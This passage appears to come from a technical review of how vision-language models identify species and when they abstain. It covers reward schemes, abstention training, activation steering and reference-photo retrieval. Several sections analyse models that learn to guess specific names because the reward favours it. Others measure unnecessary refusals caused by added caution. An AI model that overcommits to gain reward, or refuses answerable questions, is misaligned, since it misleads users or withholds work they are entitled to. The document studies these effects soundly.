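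Two details of the grading matter for overcommitment. The judge marks any answer with more than one option as wrong, so "American crow or fish crow" would earn nothing even when the two can't be told apart in the photograph. The judge also sees only the label and the answer, not the photograph. If the label is "passion flower" and the model names one species of passion flower, the judge gives it full marks without being able to check whether the species is right.

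### Rewarding the best of ten answers

SpeciaRL trains the model by reinforcement learning, which makes rewarded answers more likely. For each training photograph:

1. The model writes ten answers, each with its reasoning.
2. A judge assigns each answer to one of the six categories.
3. The best category among the ten becomes the standard for that photograph. If the best answer was finer than the label, the standard is an exact match.
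4. Every answer that meets the standard earns 1, and every other answer earns 0.
5. The training algorithm makes answers with above-average rewards more likely and the others less likely.

Suppose the photograph shows a golden-winged warbler, and the ten answers include four of "warbler", three of "bird" and three of "blue-winged warbler". The best category among them is "less specific", so the four "warbler" answers earn 1. If one of the wrong answers had been "golden-winged warbler", only that answer would have earned anything.

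The idea is to ask for as much detail as the model can manage on each photograph. The developers based this on an experiment in which the untrained model answered 64 times per photograph. On photographs of flowers, food and pets, it gave an exact or finer name in 39.5% of attempts, but for 74.2% of the photographs it gave such a name at least once in the 64 attempts. They conclude that the model has the knowledge but doesn't express it reliably.

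With 64 attempts per photograph, however, a model can get the right label by chance. The pet photographs show 37 breeds of cat and dog. Picking a breed at random each time would hit the right one at least once for 83% of the photographs, more than the model's 73%. The flowers are better evidence that the model knows the labels, because random picks from the 102 kinds would succeed for 47% of the photographs and the model succeeded for 83%. The developers also found cases where the untrained model named a specific label in its reasoning and then answered with a broader one, which luck doesn't explain.

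### More exact names, with mixed effects on errors

The developers trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on 3,000 photographs from a standard collection of 200 bird species. They tested it on two groups of images, one of flowers, food and pets and the other of cars and aircraft. They compared SpeciaRL with the untrained model, with a prompt that added "be specific", and with two other kinds of training. In supervised tuning, the model learned to reproduce correct answers and the reasoning it had written after being shown the label. Fixed-reward tuning used reinforcement learning but rewarded only an exact or more specific name.

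| Model | Specificity, flowers, food and pets | Wrong | Abstained | Specificity, cars and aircraft | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.742 | 15.4% | 1.4% | 0.555 | 8.1% | 0.6% |
| "Be specific" | 0.816 | 16.8% | 3.4% | 0.652 | 11.0% | 1.3% |
| Supervised tuning | 0.935 | 19.3% | 0.3% | 0.789 | 14.3% | 0.1% |
| Fixed reward | 0.875 | 21.5% | 0.0% | 0.825 | 16.7% | 0.0% |
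| SpeciaRL | 0.920 | 15.2% | 0.0% | 0.818 | 14.5% | 0.0% |

SpeciaRL had the highest overall score in both groups. In the first group, it made answers much more specific with almost no change in the error rate, which none of the alternatives did. On cars and aircraft, the error rate rose from 8.1% to 14.5% because errors on aircraft rose from 6.7% to 20.9%. Errors on cars fell slightly.

The results look better for organisms. On pets, wrong answers fell from 20.4% to 16.1%, while exact or finer names rose from 38% to 69%. On flowers, wrong answers fell from 12.7% to 10.5%, but answers finer than the label rose from 0.1% to 13.6% of the total, and nobody checked whether the added detail was right. If all of it was wrong, the error rate on flowers rose to 24.1%. Some of it was probably right, so the true rate is likely between 10.5% and 24.1%.

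SpeciaRL also sometimes wrote *Felis catus* for a cat or *Canis lupus familiaris* for a dog. Its developers suspect it learned this from being rewarded for scientific names of birds. The scientific names look more expert than "cat" or "dog" but contain no more information.

### Why the model stopped abstaining

Full abstention fell to 0.0% in both groups. This changed few answers because the untrained model rarely abstained, but the reward explains why abstention fell. An abstention earns 1 only if none of the ten answers was right at any level. If even one of the ten answers for a photograph of a bird is "bird", every abstention for that photograph earns nothing. The developers included a rule that lowers the standard to "abstain" when all ten answers are wrong, but it has no effect because none of those ten answers is an abstention that could earn the reward.

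One lucky guess has the same effect on a correct general answer. Suppose that "warbler" is certain to be right, that any attempt to name the species is right with probability $p$, and that the other nine answers all attempt it. An answer of "warbler" earns 1 only if all nine miss, which has probability $(1-p)^9$. Another attempt at the species earns 1 with probability $p$. The two pay equally when

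$$p = (1-p)^9$$

which gives $p \approx 0.18$. Naming the species therefore pays once its chance of being right exceeds about 18%, although it would then be wrong up to four times out of five.

The break-even point depends on how often the model already guesses. The break-even point is 28% if only four of the other nine answers attempt the species and the rest say "warbler", and 50% if only one does. So as training makes guesses more common, it also lowers the break-even point. This calculation assumes that the attempts vary independently. If the model has settled on one name, it will repeat it, so its attempts will be either all right or all wrong, and the break-even point is 50%.

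Even an 18% threshold is stricter than the fixed reward, which favors a guess with any chance of being right. Fixed rewards with partial credit are stricter still. The developers tested one that gave 1 for an exact name, 0.75 for a less specific one and 0.5 for a generic one. If the generic answer is certain to be right, naming the species is worthwhile only when its chance of being right is above 50%. This reward produced the fewest errors of any version on flowers, food and pets, at 12.6%, and its overall score was 0.878, compared with 0.883 for SpeciaRL. It looks like the better choice for anyone mainly worried about wrong names, though the gap in errors is under three points and could partly reflect chance differences between training runs.

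Adding a reward of 0.25 for abstaining did not restore abstentions, which stayed at 0.0%, and errors rose to 16.5%. When a wrong answer carries no penalty and "flower" earns 0.5, a model that can recognize a flower scores higher by answering "flower" than by abstaining.

Prompting achieved some of the same results without training. One prompt told the model not to guess, to abstain if unsure and otherwise to give the most specific label that the evidence supported. With this prompt, the error rate on flowers, food and pets was 15.1%, about the same as SpeciaRL's, but specificity was lower, at 0.814 compared with 0.920. On cars and aircraft, the error rate was 9.8%, below SpeciaRL's 14.5%.

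### Birds as the test instead of the training set

The same work includes a less flattering result for organisms. The developers also trained separate versions on flowers, food and pets and tested each of them on birds:

| Training photographs | Exact species | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23.0% | 11.0% |
| Food | 33.2% | 21.0% |
| Flowers | 49.2% | 29.0% |
| Pets | 53.1% | 36.7% |
| Birds | 92.7% | 6.7% |

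Training on pets more than doubled the share of birds that the model named exactly, but also more than tripled the share it got wrong. It gave about 26 extra wrong names for every 30 extra right ones. The model had learned to give specific names, and it did the same for birds without the knowledge to support those names.

The version trained on birds could identify them, but it named a species (or something finer) for every test photograph, never a broader group such as "warbler". That is reasonable when the test shows the same 200 species as the training set. The number of training photographs also mattered. With 100 instead of 3,000, the model named 53% of the test birds exactly and got 33.5% wrong. A model can apparently learn to answer with species names from very few photographs, long before it can identify the species reliably.

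None of these tests included unfamiliar organisms or photographs that experts had judged unanswerable. The flowers, pet breeds and birds are all in collections that researchers have used for more than a decade, and there are plenty of photographs of each kind online. The tests can't show what SpeciaRL would do with a moth from an Ecuadorian light sheet, but the results on birds suggest that it would name more species than the untrained model and get many of them wrong.

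### Paying for "I don't know"

A reward can pay for abstention directly, as in the earlier experiment in which an explicit statement of uncertainty earned as much as a correct answer. Liang, Zhai and Kang (2026), in *Abstain-R1*, used a more selective reward for text questions. They trained a language model with 3 billion parameters, mostly on mathematical problems, about 30% of which had no answer. One example asks for the value of $x^2 + y$ without ever defining $y$. The model earned the following, plus a point for correct formatting:

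| Response | Answerable question | Unanswerable question |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 1 | Not possible |
| Wrong or invented answer | 0 | 0 |
| "I don't know", with the wrong reason or none | −1 | 0.3 |
| "I don't know", with the right reason | −1 | 1 |

A second language model checks whether the stated reason matches the reference. Most of the reward for abstaining depends on that reason, so a stock refusal can't earn the full reward. Liang and colleagues report that training substantially improved how the model handled unanswerable questions while preserving strong performance on answerable ones. They describe it as competitive with much larger systems, such as DeepSeek-R1, on unanswerable questions.

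Rewarding models for giving the right reason for abstaining might correct a tendency seen in RealBirdID, where they cite image quality when only the bird's call could settle the species. Under a reward like this one, citing image quality in such a case would score 0.3 instead of 1.

The penalty in the middle column, however, applies to every refusal of an answerable question, even when the model does not know the answer. A sharp photograph of a rare beetle is answerable because a specialist could name the beetle. A model that had never seen the species would lose a point for abstaining but none for inventing a name. The reward therefore teaches a model to recognise questions that nobody could answer from the information given, but discourages it from abstaining when it lacks the knowledge to answer. Applied unchanged to species identification, it might help with unanswerable images but worsen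 overcommitment on unfamiliar specimens.

The penalty also discourages refusal when the model is uncertain whether a question is answerable. Suppose the model has no chance of answering correctly and assigns probability $u$ to the question being unanswerable. If it can't give the right reason for refusing, the expected reward for refusing is $0.3u - (1-u)$, which is above 0 only when $u$ exceeds 77%. If it can always give the right reason, the expected reward is positive when $u$ exceeds 50%.

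### Rewarding the description and the judgement separately

A model can describe a photograph correctly and still draw too confident a conclusion from it. Reddy, Yang and Zhai (2026), in *HumblePRM*, tried to train small vision-language models not to do this. Their images were related to safety rather than species identification. In one example, the user asks for advice about a pile of unlabeled capsules that could be vitamins or illegal drugs.

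The model has to describe what is visible, judge whether that is enough to support a conclusion, and then reply. A separate small model, the reward model, marks each of these three parts as right or wrong. Reddy and colleagues trained the reward model on 3,000 written examples. Half were correct throughout, a quarter misdescribed the image and then reasoned sensibly from the mistake, and a quarter described the image correctly but then claimed unwarranted confidence. For comparison, they trained a second reward model on the same examples but had it mark only the final reply.

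| Trained model and reward | Accuracy on clear images | Abstained because of ambiguity, ambiguous images |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 2B, untrained | 47.4% | 48.7% |
| Qwen 3.5 2B, final reply marked | 54.7% | 48.3% |
| Qwen 3.5 2B, each part marked | 54.1% | 61.6% |
| Gemma 4 E4B, untrained | 60.1% | 59.0% |
| Gemma 4 E4B, final reply marked | 62.6% | 55.4% |
| Gemma 4 E4B, each part marked | 63.2% | 63.6% |

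A refusal counted in the last column only if the model gave the ambiguity of the image as its reason. Marking each part raised the rate of these refusals by 13 points for Qwen and by about 5 for Gemma. Marking only the final reply did not raise it for either, although both reward models had learned from the same examples. This is probably because a single mark can't show whether the model misread the image or read it correctly and then concluded too much from it.

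The size of the effect is uncertain. To measure unnecessary refusals, Reddy and colleagues had the same judge, GPT-5.4, score the responses again under different instructions. On ambiguous images, the judge had first counted abstentions in 48.7% of untrained Qwen's responses and 61.6% of trained Qwen's. Under the new instructions, it counted 21.8% and 91.1%. Training therefore increased abstention under both sets of instructions, but by 13 points under the first and 69 under the second. No people checked the judge's decisions or the labels of the ambiguous images, and the researchers didn't repeat the training to see how much the results vary.

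Under the second set of instructions, refusals of clear, harmless images rose from 0.3% to 4.8%. Marking only the final reply raised them to 11.7% and reduced correct abstentions.

The three-part format resembles how an entomologist works. A description might note that the veins of the front wing are out of focus, so the judgement would be that *Netelia*, *Enicospilus* and *Dicamptus* can't be separated. But the model would have to have learned that those veins matter. In the capsule example, the label is obviously missing, but if a bird can be identified only by its song, an accurate description of a sharp photograph would contain no reason to abstain.

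### A sign of missing evidence inside the model

Models may detect that the evidence is missing and answer anyway. He and Chen (2026), in *From Knowing to Abstaining*, tested this with 1,852 questions about ordinary photographs, half of which were unanswerable. The questions covered details such as the number of objects, their colour or the text on a sign. In most unanswerable cases, the object was too small or was hidden, and birds often can't be named for the same reasons.

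They tested 11 models on the 300 test questions in two ways, asking each question directly and asking whether a viewer could reliably answer it from the image.

| Models | Unanswerable: declined when just asked | Unanswerable: rejected when asked to judge | Answerable: attempted when just asked | Answerable: accepted when asked to judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight open models, average | 11.4% | 78.0% | 100.0% | 77.2% |
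| Three commercial models, average | 16.3% | 94.9% | 98.0% | 68.4% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 11.9% | 89.4% | 100.0% | 90.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 14.6% | 98.7% | 96.7% | 38.4% |

Some of the improvement is only a greater tendency to reject questions, whether or not they can be answered. Claude Haiku 4.5 rejected nearly all of the unanswerable questions, but also most of the answerable ones. GPT-5.4-mini could tell the two kinds apart, judging about 90% of each correctly when asked whether they were answerable, but it declined only 12% of the unanswerable ones when it wasn't asked to judge.

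He and Chen then looked inside two open models, Qwen2.5-VL-3B and 7B. Each layer of such a model produces a vector, called a hidden state, for every token. The researchers took the hidden state of the last token of the question, just before the model starts to answer. For each layer, they averaged these vectors over the answerable training questions, which gives $\mu_A$, and over the unanswerable ones, which gives $\mu_U$. The difference between the averages gives a direction, and a new question with hidden state $h$ gets the score

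$$z = \frac{(h - c)\cdot d}{\sigma}, \qquad d = \frac{\mu_A - \mu_U}{\lVert \mu_A - \mu_U \rVert}$$

where $c$ is the midpoint between the two averages and $\sigma$ scales the result. A positive score means that the hidden state lies closer to those of the answerable questions.

In one of the later layers of the 7B model, a random answerable question scored higher than a random unanswerable one 94.7% of the time, even when the model was given only the question and went on to answer nearly everything. The direction found from the "can this be answered?" prompts separated the two kinds of plain question almost as well, at 94.0%. The two prompts therefore produce much the same internal signal, but the model acts on it only when asked whether the question can be answered.

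RealBirdID's near-chance result isn't a fair comparison, because "What species is this?" doesn't specify which detail to look for, unlike a question such as "What number is on the distant blue billboard?" Applying the same procedure to RealBirdID's photographs would show whether hidden states contain a signal there too.

### Turning the signal into a decision

He and Chen's method, Rep2Act, makes the model commit itself before it answers. The model first produces a single letter, A for answerable or U for unanswerable, and then its reasoning and reply. Two estimates determine the letter. One, $P_H$, comes from a small classifier that reads the hidden states, and the other, $P_V$, from the probabilities that the model itself gives to the two letters:

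$$P(\text{A}) = \alpha P_H + (1-\alpha)P_V$$

The model answers if this value is at least 0.5. The weight $\alpha$ came from a separate set of questions. Training also widens the gap between the probabilities of the two letters and penalises the model when its reply would fit the opposite letter just as well. Without that penalty, 11% of the replies did not match the chosen letter.

The 3B model declined 86.0% of the 150 unanswerable test questions, up from 13.3%, an increase of 109 questions. The share of answerable questions that it attempted fell from 100% to 86.7%, or 20 fewer questions. Ordinary supervised tuning was less effective. When the training replies were short and contained no reasoning, the model attempted 98% of the answerable questions but declined only 28% of the unanswerable ones.

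Forcing a model to refuse doesn't ensure that it gives a good reason. In a rival method, a classifier decides when to abstain and inserts the words "Sorry, this question is unanswerable, because", which the model then completes. This method chose correctly between answering and abstaining 81% of the time. When the researchers also required a correct answer or a correct reason, its success rate was only 26%, below the untrained model's 30%. For one distant billboard too blurred to read, the model's stated reason was that the image contained no billboard.

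The trained signal barely transfers to other tests, which is the larger problem for species identification. Rep2Act separated answerable from unanswerable questions with a score of 93 on He and Chen's own test, where guessing would give 50. On two other tests of unanswerable questions about images, it scored 57 and 58. One of them includes geometry problems and tables, so some loss is unsurprising, but the other uses photographs of everyday scenes. A version for moths would probably need moth photographs that experts had marked as answerable or unanswerable at each rank.

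### Steering with a few internal features

Steering is meant to have a similar effect without retraining the model. *Dr. No* (Hasanov, Renzulli and colleagues, 2026) uses a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that rewrites each hidden state as a combination of a few "features" from a large set, here 32,768. Some features are active mainly in particular situations.

The researchers gave LLaVA 1.6, an open model with 7 billion parameters, multiple-choice questions about images, each with "Unanswerable" among the options. They made some questions unanswerable by, for example, swapping the image, asking about an absent object or removing the right answer from the list. They then looked for features that were more active when the model correctly chose "Unanswerable" than when it correctly chose another option. The best single feature separated the two cases almost perfectly, with a score of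 99.8.

That score is less impressive than it seems, because the researchers kept only the questions that the model answered correctly. The feature therefore also separates cases where the model was about to choose "Unanswerable" from cases where it was about to choose another answer. It may reflect that choice more than any recognition that evidence is missing.

To steer the model, the researchers add a vector to its hidden states while it reads the question:

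$$h' = h + g\,\alpha\,(v_A - v_C)$$

Here $v_A$ combines the directions of three features linked to abstaining, $v_C$ combines three linked to answering, and $\alpha$ sets the strength. The factor $g$ lies between 0 and 1 and is larger when the abstention features are already active, which is meant to limit refusals of answerable questions. The procedure adds about 1% to the running time.

On UNK-VQA, a test with answerable and unanswerable questions about photographs, the results were:

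| Method | Answerable questions right | Unanswerable questions declined | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 37.5% | 33.2% | 35.2 |
| Prompt telling the model to abstain | 6.1% | 93.8% | 11.5 |
| Threshold on the model's rating of its own answer | 30.4% | 48.5% | 37.3 |
| Steering without the autoencoder | 33.1% | 45.2% | 38.2 |
| *Dr. No* | 31.5% | 50.3% | 38.7 |

Steering raised correct refusals by 17 points but lowered correct answers by 6 points, a loss of about one in six of the questions the model had been getting right. The prompt reduced correct answers far more, because it made the model decline almost every question, including most of those it could have answered.

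Hasanov and colleagues' method had the best result, but simpler methods came close. Steering along a direction taken from the hidden states, without the autoencoder, was only half a point behind. Adding a fixed bonus to the "Unanswerable" option reached 38.0 at its best setting, although choosing that setting from the test results slightly inflates the score. The main evidence that the chosen features matter is that steering with random ones left the harmonic mean at 35.6, about where it started.

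Another of their tests is closer to identifying an unfamiliar species from a list. The question suits the image, but the right answer is missing from the options. The model gets credit only if it answers the original question correctly and also rejects the version without the right answer. Steering raised the success rate from 24.6% to 30.2%, while a simple threshold on the probability of the model's answer reached 41.3%. Steering did best when the question didn't suit the image at all, which seldom happens when someone asks what species is in a photograph.

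### What extra caution costs

All three of the methods that trained or steered a model on images to make it abstain also made it decline some questions that it should have answered:

| Method and material | Abstains when it should | Answerable or clear cases |
|---|---|---|
| HumblePRM, images related to safety | 21.8% to 91.1% | Helps: 99.7% to 95.2% |
| Rep2Act, general photographs | 13.3% to 86.0% | Attempts an answer: 100% to 86.7% |
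| *Dr. No*, general photographs | 33.2% to 50.3% | Answers correctly: 37.5% to 31.5% |

The last column doesn't measure the same thing in every row, so it can't be used to rank them. Rep2Act's figure counts it as a loss when the model declines a question it would have got wrong, even though nothing is lost in that case. The figure for *Dr. No* counts only lost correct answers.

As with the alarms for unknown moths, the share of refusals that are unnecessary depends on how common unanswerable photographs are. Half of He and Chen's test was unanswerable, and at that rate about 13% of Rep2Act's refusals would be unnecessary. If only one photograph in ten were unanswerable, then out of 1,000 photographs Rep2Act would decline 86 unanswerable and 120 answerable ones, so 58% of its refusals would be unnecessary. A birding app whose users mostly upload clear pictures of common garden birds would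 be closer to the second case.

A needless refusal can do less harm in taxonomy than in these tests, because the model can still give the genus or family. HumblePRM, Rep2Act and *Dr. No* only choose between answering and declining. One could adapt Rep2Act by having the model decide A or U separately for species, genus and family, then report the finest rank marked A. That would require training photographs labelled A or U by an expert at each rank. RealBirdID's unanswerable photographs would be a starting point for birds.

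## Comparing the specimen with reference photographs

Most of the methods described so far have a model name an organism from what it learned in training, even if they also train it to abstain. A model can instead compare the photograph with labelled pictures of candidate species, as a birder does with a field guide, and check whether any of them match. A reference collection is easier to update than the model, because a museum can cover a newly described moth by adding its pictures.

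### How DeepTaxon chooses a species or rejects them all

Wang, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *DeepTaxon*, built a system that identifies a photograph in three steps:

1. An image encoder searches 400,000 labelled iNaturalist photographs of 10,000 species for the closest matches. In the standard setting, it keeps the 16 most similar species, with four pictures of each.
2. A generative model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, receives the new photograph, the reference pictures and each candidate's full classification. It compares them in writing.
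3. The model either gives the classification of one candidate or answers "Discovery", which means that none of them fits.

In one published example, the specimen is a western pygmy-blue butterfly, and the search correctly ranked that species first. Before training, the model detected the same orange wings and white edges in the reference pictures but rejected all 16 candidates on the vague grounds of "different patterns and colors". After training, it matched the orange forewings, blue hindwings and white margins to the first candidate and named the species.

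The search alone identifies species poorly, but its top candidates usually include the right one. The most similar species was correct for 34.6% of the test photographs, and the correct species was among the top 16 for 79.8%. DeepTaxon's written comparison is meant to pick the correct species from those 16.

### Training labels that come from the search

Nobody has to label the training examples as known or new. The right answer is the true species if the search finds it, and "Discovery" if it doesn't.

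In the first training stage, the model learned from 76,621 written comparisons, of which 16,912 ended in "Discovery". Another vision-language model, Doubao Seed 1.6 Vision, wrote the comparisons, and the researchers kept only those that reached the right answer. They searched with several image encoders because the weaker ones miss the true species more often and so supply more "Discovery" examples.

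The second stage was reinforcement learning on 10,500 harder cases, including many that Doubao had got wrong. The model received a reward of 1 for the right decision, whether that was a species or "Discovery", and 0.1 for using the required format.

This reward penalizes a wrong name no more than a wrong "Discovery", so guessing can increase the expected reward, as it does under right-or-wrong grading. If two crow species on the list look identical in the photograph, naming either one is right about half the time, while "Discovery" is always wrong. The reward therefore trains the model to reject a list that probably lacks the true species, but not to abstain when species on the list can't be told apart in the photograph.

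### Identification and discovery results

Wang and colleagues tested identification on 10,000 new photographs, one for each species in the collection, and discovery on flowers, butterflies, dogs, food, cars and aircraft that the collection did not include. One of their baselines was a conventional image classifier with a threshold on its highest probability.

| Method | Known species named correctly | Unlisted flowers rejected | Unlisted butterflies rejected | Unlisted dogs rejected | Food rejected |
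|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier with threshold | 38.2% | 26.2% | 9.2% | 33.1% | 74.5% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B with references, untrained | 24.9% | 16.3% | 13.2% | 33.7% | 95.7% |
| After the first stage | 57.8% | 44.6% | 12.5% | 34.9% | 95.9% |
| DeepTaxon, after both stages | 60.1% | 49.4% | 15.6% | 42.9% | 95.7% |

The comparison with the classifier exaggerates DeepTaxon's advantage in naming known species. The classifier learned from about 10 photographs per species, the same ones used to build DeepTaxon's training examples, while DeepTaxon could also consult about 40 per species in the collection. The rise from 34.6% for the search alone to 60.1% for DeepTaxon is better evidence, because both figures depend on the same collection. When the search had found the true species, DeepTaxon picked it about three quarters of the time.

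Lengthening the list of candidate species improves accuracy, but by smaller and smaller amounts. With 32 candidates instead of 16, the search found the true species for 86.5% of the photographs, but DeepTaxon's accuracy rose only to 61.6%.

DeepTaxon rejected nearly all of the images of food, cars and aircraft, but so did the untrained model. DeepTaxon rejected only 15.6% of the unlisted butterflies and gave the rest wrong species names, because its only other option was to pick a candidate. A weaker classifier with a different rejection score rejected slightly more of the butterflies, 18.9%, but named only 19% of the known species correctly.

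The published results also don't show how often DeepTaxon rejected a known species. Such a rejection counts as a failed identification, just as a wrong name does. Without the rate of false rejections, it is hard to tell how much of the improvement on flowers came from better judgement and how much from rejecting more often.

### A missed species is not a new species

Wang and colleagues call a specimen novel if the reference collection lacks enough evidence to identify it. But their training labels depend only on whether the search put the true species on a short list. The reference collection covers the same 10,000 species as the first-stage training photographs, so every "Discovery" example in that stage was a known species that the search had missed.

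In the second stage, 500 of the 1,506 "Discovery" examples came from comparing photographs with a collection that actually lacked their subject. These 500 make up less than 3% of the "Discovery" examples across both stages. The model mostly learned to recognise that a particular set of candidates doesn't fit, which is useful but different from recognising that a species is new.

The difference would matter in a survey that treated rejected photographs as discoveries. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 photographs show species missing from the collection, and that the model compares pictures perfectly. It would correctly reject the candidates for those 50. But the search would also miss the true species for about 20% of the other 950, so the model would reject the candidates for another 192. Only 21% of the rejected photographs would show species missing from the collection. A user could reduce this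 problem by repeating the search for each rejected photograph with a longer list or a different encoder.

Wang and colleagues argue that missed species make good training examples because the candidates look similar to them, whereas many tests of unknown images use unrelated objects. That is reasonable, but the training raised the rejection rate for butterflies only from 13.2% to 15.6%.

### When a close relative is in the collection

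The butterfly result is probably due to close relatives in the collection. The collection included 70 of the butterfly dataset's 200 species, so many of the other 130 would have had a similar-looking relative there. DeepTaxon can compare butterflies well when the right species is available. With a reference collection made from the butterfly dataset, it named 80.4% correctly, while Qwen2.5-VL-72B, which is about ten times larger, named 20.1% correctly without references.

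Ding, Qi and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of relatives more directly in *FieldGuideRAG*. Their system shows a general model the new photograph beside one reference picture at a time and asks whether both show the same species. It scores each candidate by the probability of "yes". To test whether the system could detect missing species, they removed each photograph's true species from the collection and left its relatives in. For most groups from iNaturalist, they had chosen genera with at least three species, so at least two close relatives remained.

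The results below show how well the best match distinguished photographs whose species was in the reference set from those whose species was missing. They use the scale where guessing scores 50.

| Group | Highest similarity in the search | Highest "same species" score, Qwen3-VL-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Birds, iNaturalist | 57.0 | 64.8 |
| Fungi, iNaturalist | 58.3 | 69.1 |
| Moths and butterflies, iNaturalist | 54.1 | 64.6 |
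| Plants, iNaturalist | 58.3 | 64.3 |
| 200 North American birds | 66.3 | 80.7 |

Direct comparison worked better than similarity alone in every group, but it was still a weak detector for the iNaturalist groups. A model can apparently accept a related species as a match when the true species isn't among the reference photographs.

Models can do much better at comparing two photographs in other tests. In *Same or Not?* (Marsili, Mehta and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4o correctly judged whether two photographs of animals or plants showed the same species 94.3% of the time. Qwen2.5-VL-3B scored 74.4%, and training it on pairs of household objects raised this to 92.7%. Such scores depend on how similar the mismatched species are, so a model that can tell most species apart may still fail on two moths in the same genus.

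### What makes a useful reference

A good match also depends on the reference picture. In one of Ding and colleagues' examples, the only picture of a ringed kingfisher was a backlit silhouette, and the model chose a belted kingfisher instead. Having more pictures of each species helped Qwen3-VL-8B choose among four candidate birds. It was right 55.4% of the time with one picture per species, and 68.3% of the time when the system had three per species and showed it the one most similar to the specimen.

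Written descriptions help less than photographs. For moths and butterflies, the same model chose correctly 13.6% of the time when given only the candidates' names, 16.0% when Wikipedia descriptions were added, and 23.6% when photographs were added instead. Another system, *Neural Catalog* (2025), searches written summaries of more than 10,000 bird species, but leaves for future work whether a summary contains enough information for an identification.

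The order of the pictures can also affect the answer. When Ding and colleagues showed Qwen2.5-VL-7B four candidate birds at once, it was right 86.5% of the time if the correct bird came first and 57.4% if it came last. DeepTaxon uses the same base model and by default shows it 64 reference pictures at once, so it may also favour the species the search ranks first, although its training may have reduced that preference.

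### Room for a genus

DeepTaxon's prompt allows only the full classification of a listed species or "Discovery", so the model can't answer with just a genus. If a butterfly's species isn't listed but all 16 candidates belong to its genus, naming one of them overcommits, while answering "Discovery" leaves out a genus that the evidence may support.

Scores from one-to-one comparisons could support a genus-level answer when the species is uncertain. Each comparison has its own score, so a photograph of a crow might score high against both the American crow and the fish crow, and a program could then report *Corvus*. Ding and colleagues store each species' relatives in their collection, but they use this information to find candidates, not to give broader answers.

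Janati, Gautier and Barbot (2026), in *Energy Constrained Hierarchical Underwater Monitoring via Local Multi-Agent RAG*, come closer to this. Their camera system for Ifremer, the French marine research institute, can compare a photograph with the average vector of the reference pictures in each group. It does this at five ranks, from class to species, and shows the best match for each with a measure of confidence. A researcher can therefore accept the family match and disregard a weak species match.

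Another remedy is to add references for species outside the list of possible answers. In *CUBE*, Tan and colleagues count a close match to one of these outside species as evidence against the known species it resembles.

### Small experts and general models

A small classifier trained on a few labelled photographs can also supply a short list of candidates. Liu, Basu and colleagues (2025), in *Surely Large Multimodal Models (Don’t) Excel in Visual Species Recognition?*, trained such "experts" on up to 16 photographs per species, for birds, fungi, insects, weeds and molluscs. The experts averaged 59.2% accuracy, while three general models asked what species was in the image averaged between 14.8% (GPT-5-Mini) and 21.4% (Qwen2.5-VL-7B).

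The comparison favours the experts, which only had to choose from a fixed list. With the full list of names in its prompt, Qwen2.5-VL-7B averaged 35.6% accuracy. It nearly matched the expert on the 20 weeds, at 78.1% against 80.7%, but its accuracy on the 196 fungi was only 1.4%.

The researchers then combined the two by giving Qwen2.5-VL-7B the expert's five most probable species. The table shows how each addition to the prompt changed the results:

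| What the general model received | Average accuracy, all five groups | Accuracy, insects |
|---|---|---|
| Expert alone, no general model | 59.2% | 63.8% |
| Names of the expert's top five | 49.6% | 40.1% |
| Names and example photographs | 60.5% | 61.1% |
| The same, with the expert's confidence | 63.8% | 67.4% |
| The same, with an instruction to rank all five | 65.6% | 70.5% |

When given only names, the general model made the expert's answers worse, especially for insects. It improved them substantially only when it was also given both the photographs and the expert's confidence. GPT-5-Mini was the weakest of the three models without help, but reached 65.9% with the final version of the prompt.

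The benefit almost disappears when the expert is already strong. An expert based on BioCLIP scored 78.3% alone and 78.6% with Qwen added. The 78.3% is probably inflated, because BioCLIP's training data included photographs from iNaturalist, which also supplied some of the test material.

The combined system still names a species for every image. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that a confident broad answer would be better than an uncertain species name for images that even experts can't identify, and leave this for future work.

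### Sending unfamiliar animals to a larger model

When an animal matches none of its classes, a small model can also send the picture to a larger one. In *Scout*, Rastikerdar, Guan and Ganesan (2026) designed such a system for camera traps with little power and poor internet access. A small model on the camera identifies familiar species. It also scores how likely the animal is to be outside its current classes, and sends the picture to GPT-5 if the score is at least 0.5.

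If GPT-5 names a new species, Scout downloads iNaturalist photographs of it, cuts out the animals and pastes them onto empty scenes from the camera's site. It then retrains the small model on these pictures. Scout therefore uses reference photographs for training rather than comparing them with each new picture.

The researchers replayed photographs from ten cameras in each of three regions. The small model started with the ten most common species in each region. The table gives accuracy on all other species:

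| Model | Serengeti | Nkhotakota | New Hampshire |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scout | 55.5% | 59.1% | 53.7% |
| GPT-5 on every image | 65.1% | 63.8% | 56.5% |
| SpeciesNet | 84.2% | 44.0% | 78.2% |
| Small models with a fixed list | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Scout scored within 3 to 10 percentage points of the result from sending every picture to GPT-5, and used 59% to 71% less energy on the camera. SpeciesNet scored high in the Serengeti partly because its training included photographs from there.

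"Novel" here means new to the small model. GPT-5 may have seen thousands of pictures of the same animal, and Scout can learn a species only if iNaturalist has a record of it. The results are therefore weak evidence about species that are unfamiliar to every model. The overall scores also imply that the novel species made up only about 7% of the images from the Serengeti, 10% from Nkhotakota and 2% from New Hampshire.

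Scout was weakest on the rarest animals. In New Hampshire, the species it discovered appeared 20 times on average, and those it missed appeared three times. The small model has few chances to flag a rare animal as unfamiliar, and each time it fails to do so, it gives the animal the name of a species it can already identify.

GPT-5's mistakes can also persist. It misidentified between 35% and 44% of the pictures of novel species when it received every image. Rastikerdar and colleagues prompt it for either a species already on Scout's list or a new scientific name, and describe no option to answer "unknown". If it gives the wrong species, Scout can download photographs of that species and train the small model to recognise it. The camera may then repeat the wrong name without querying GPT-5 again.
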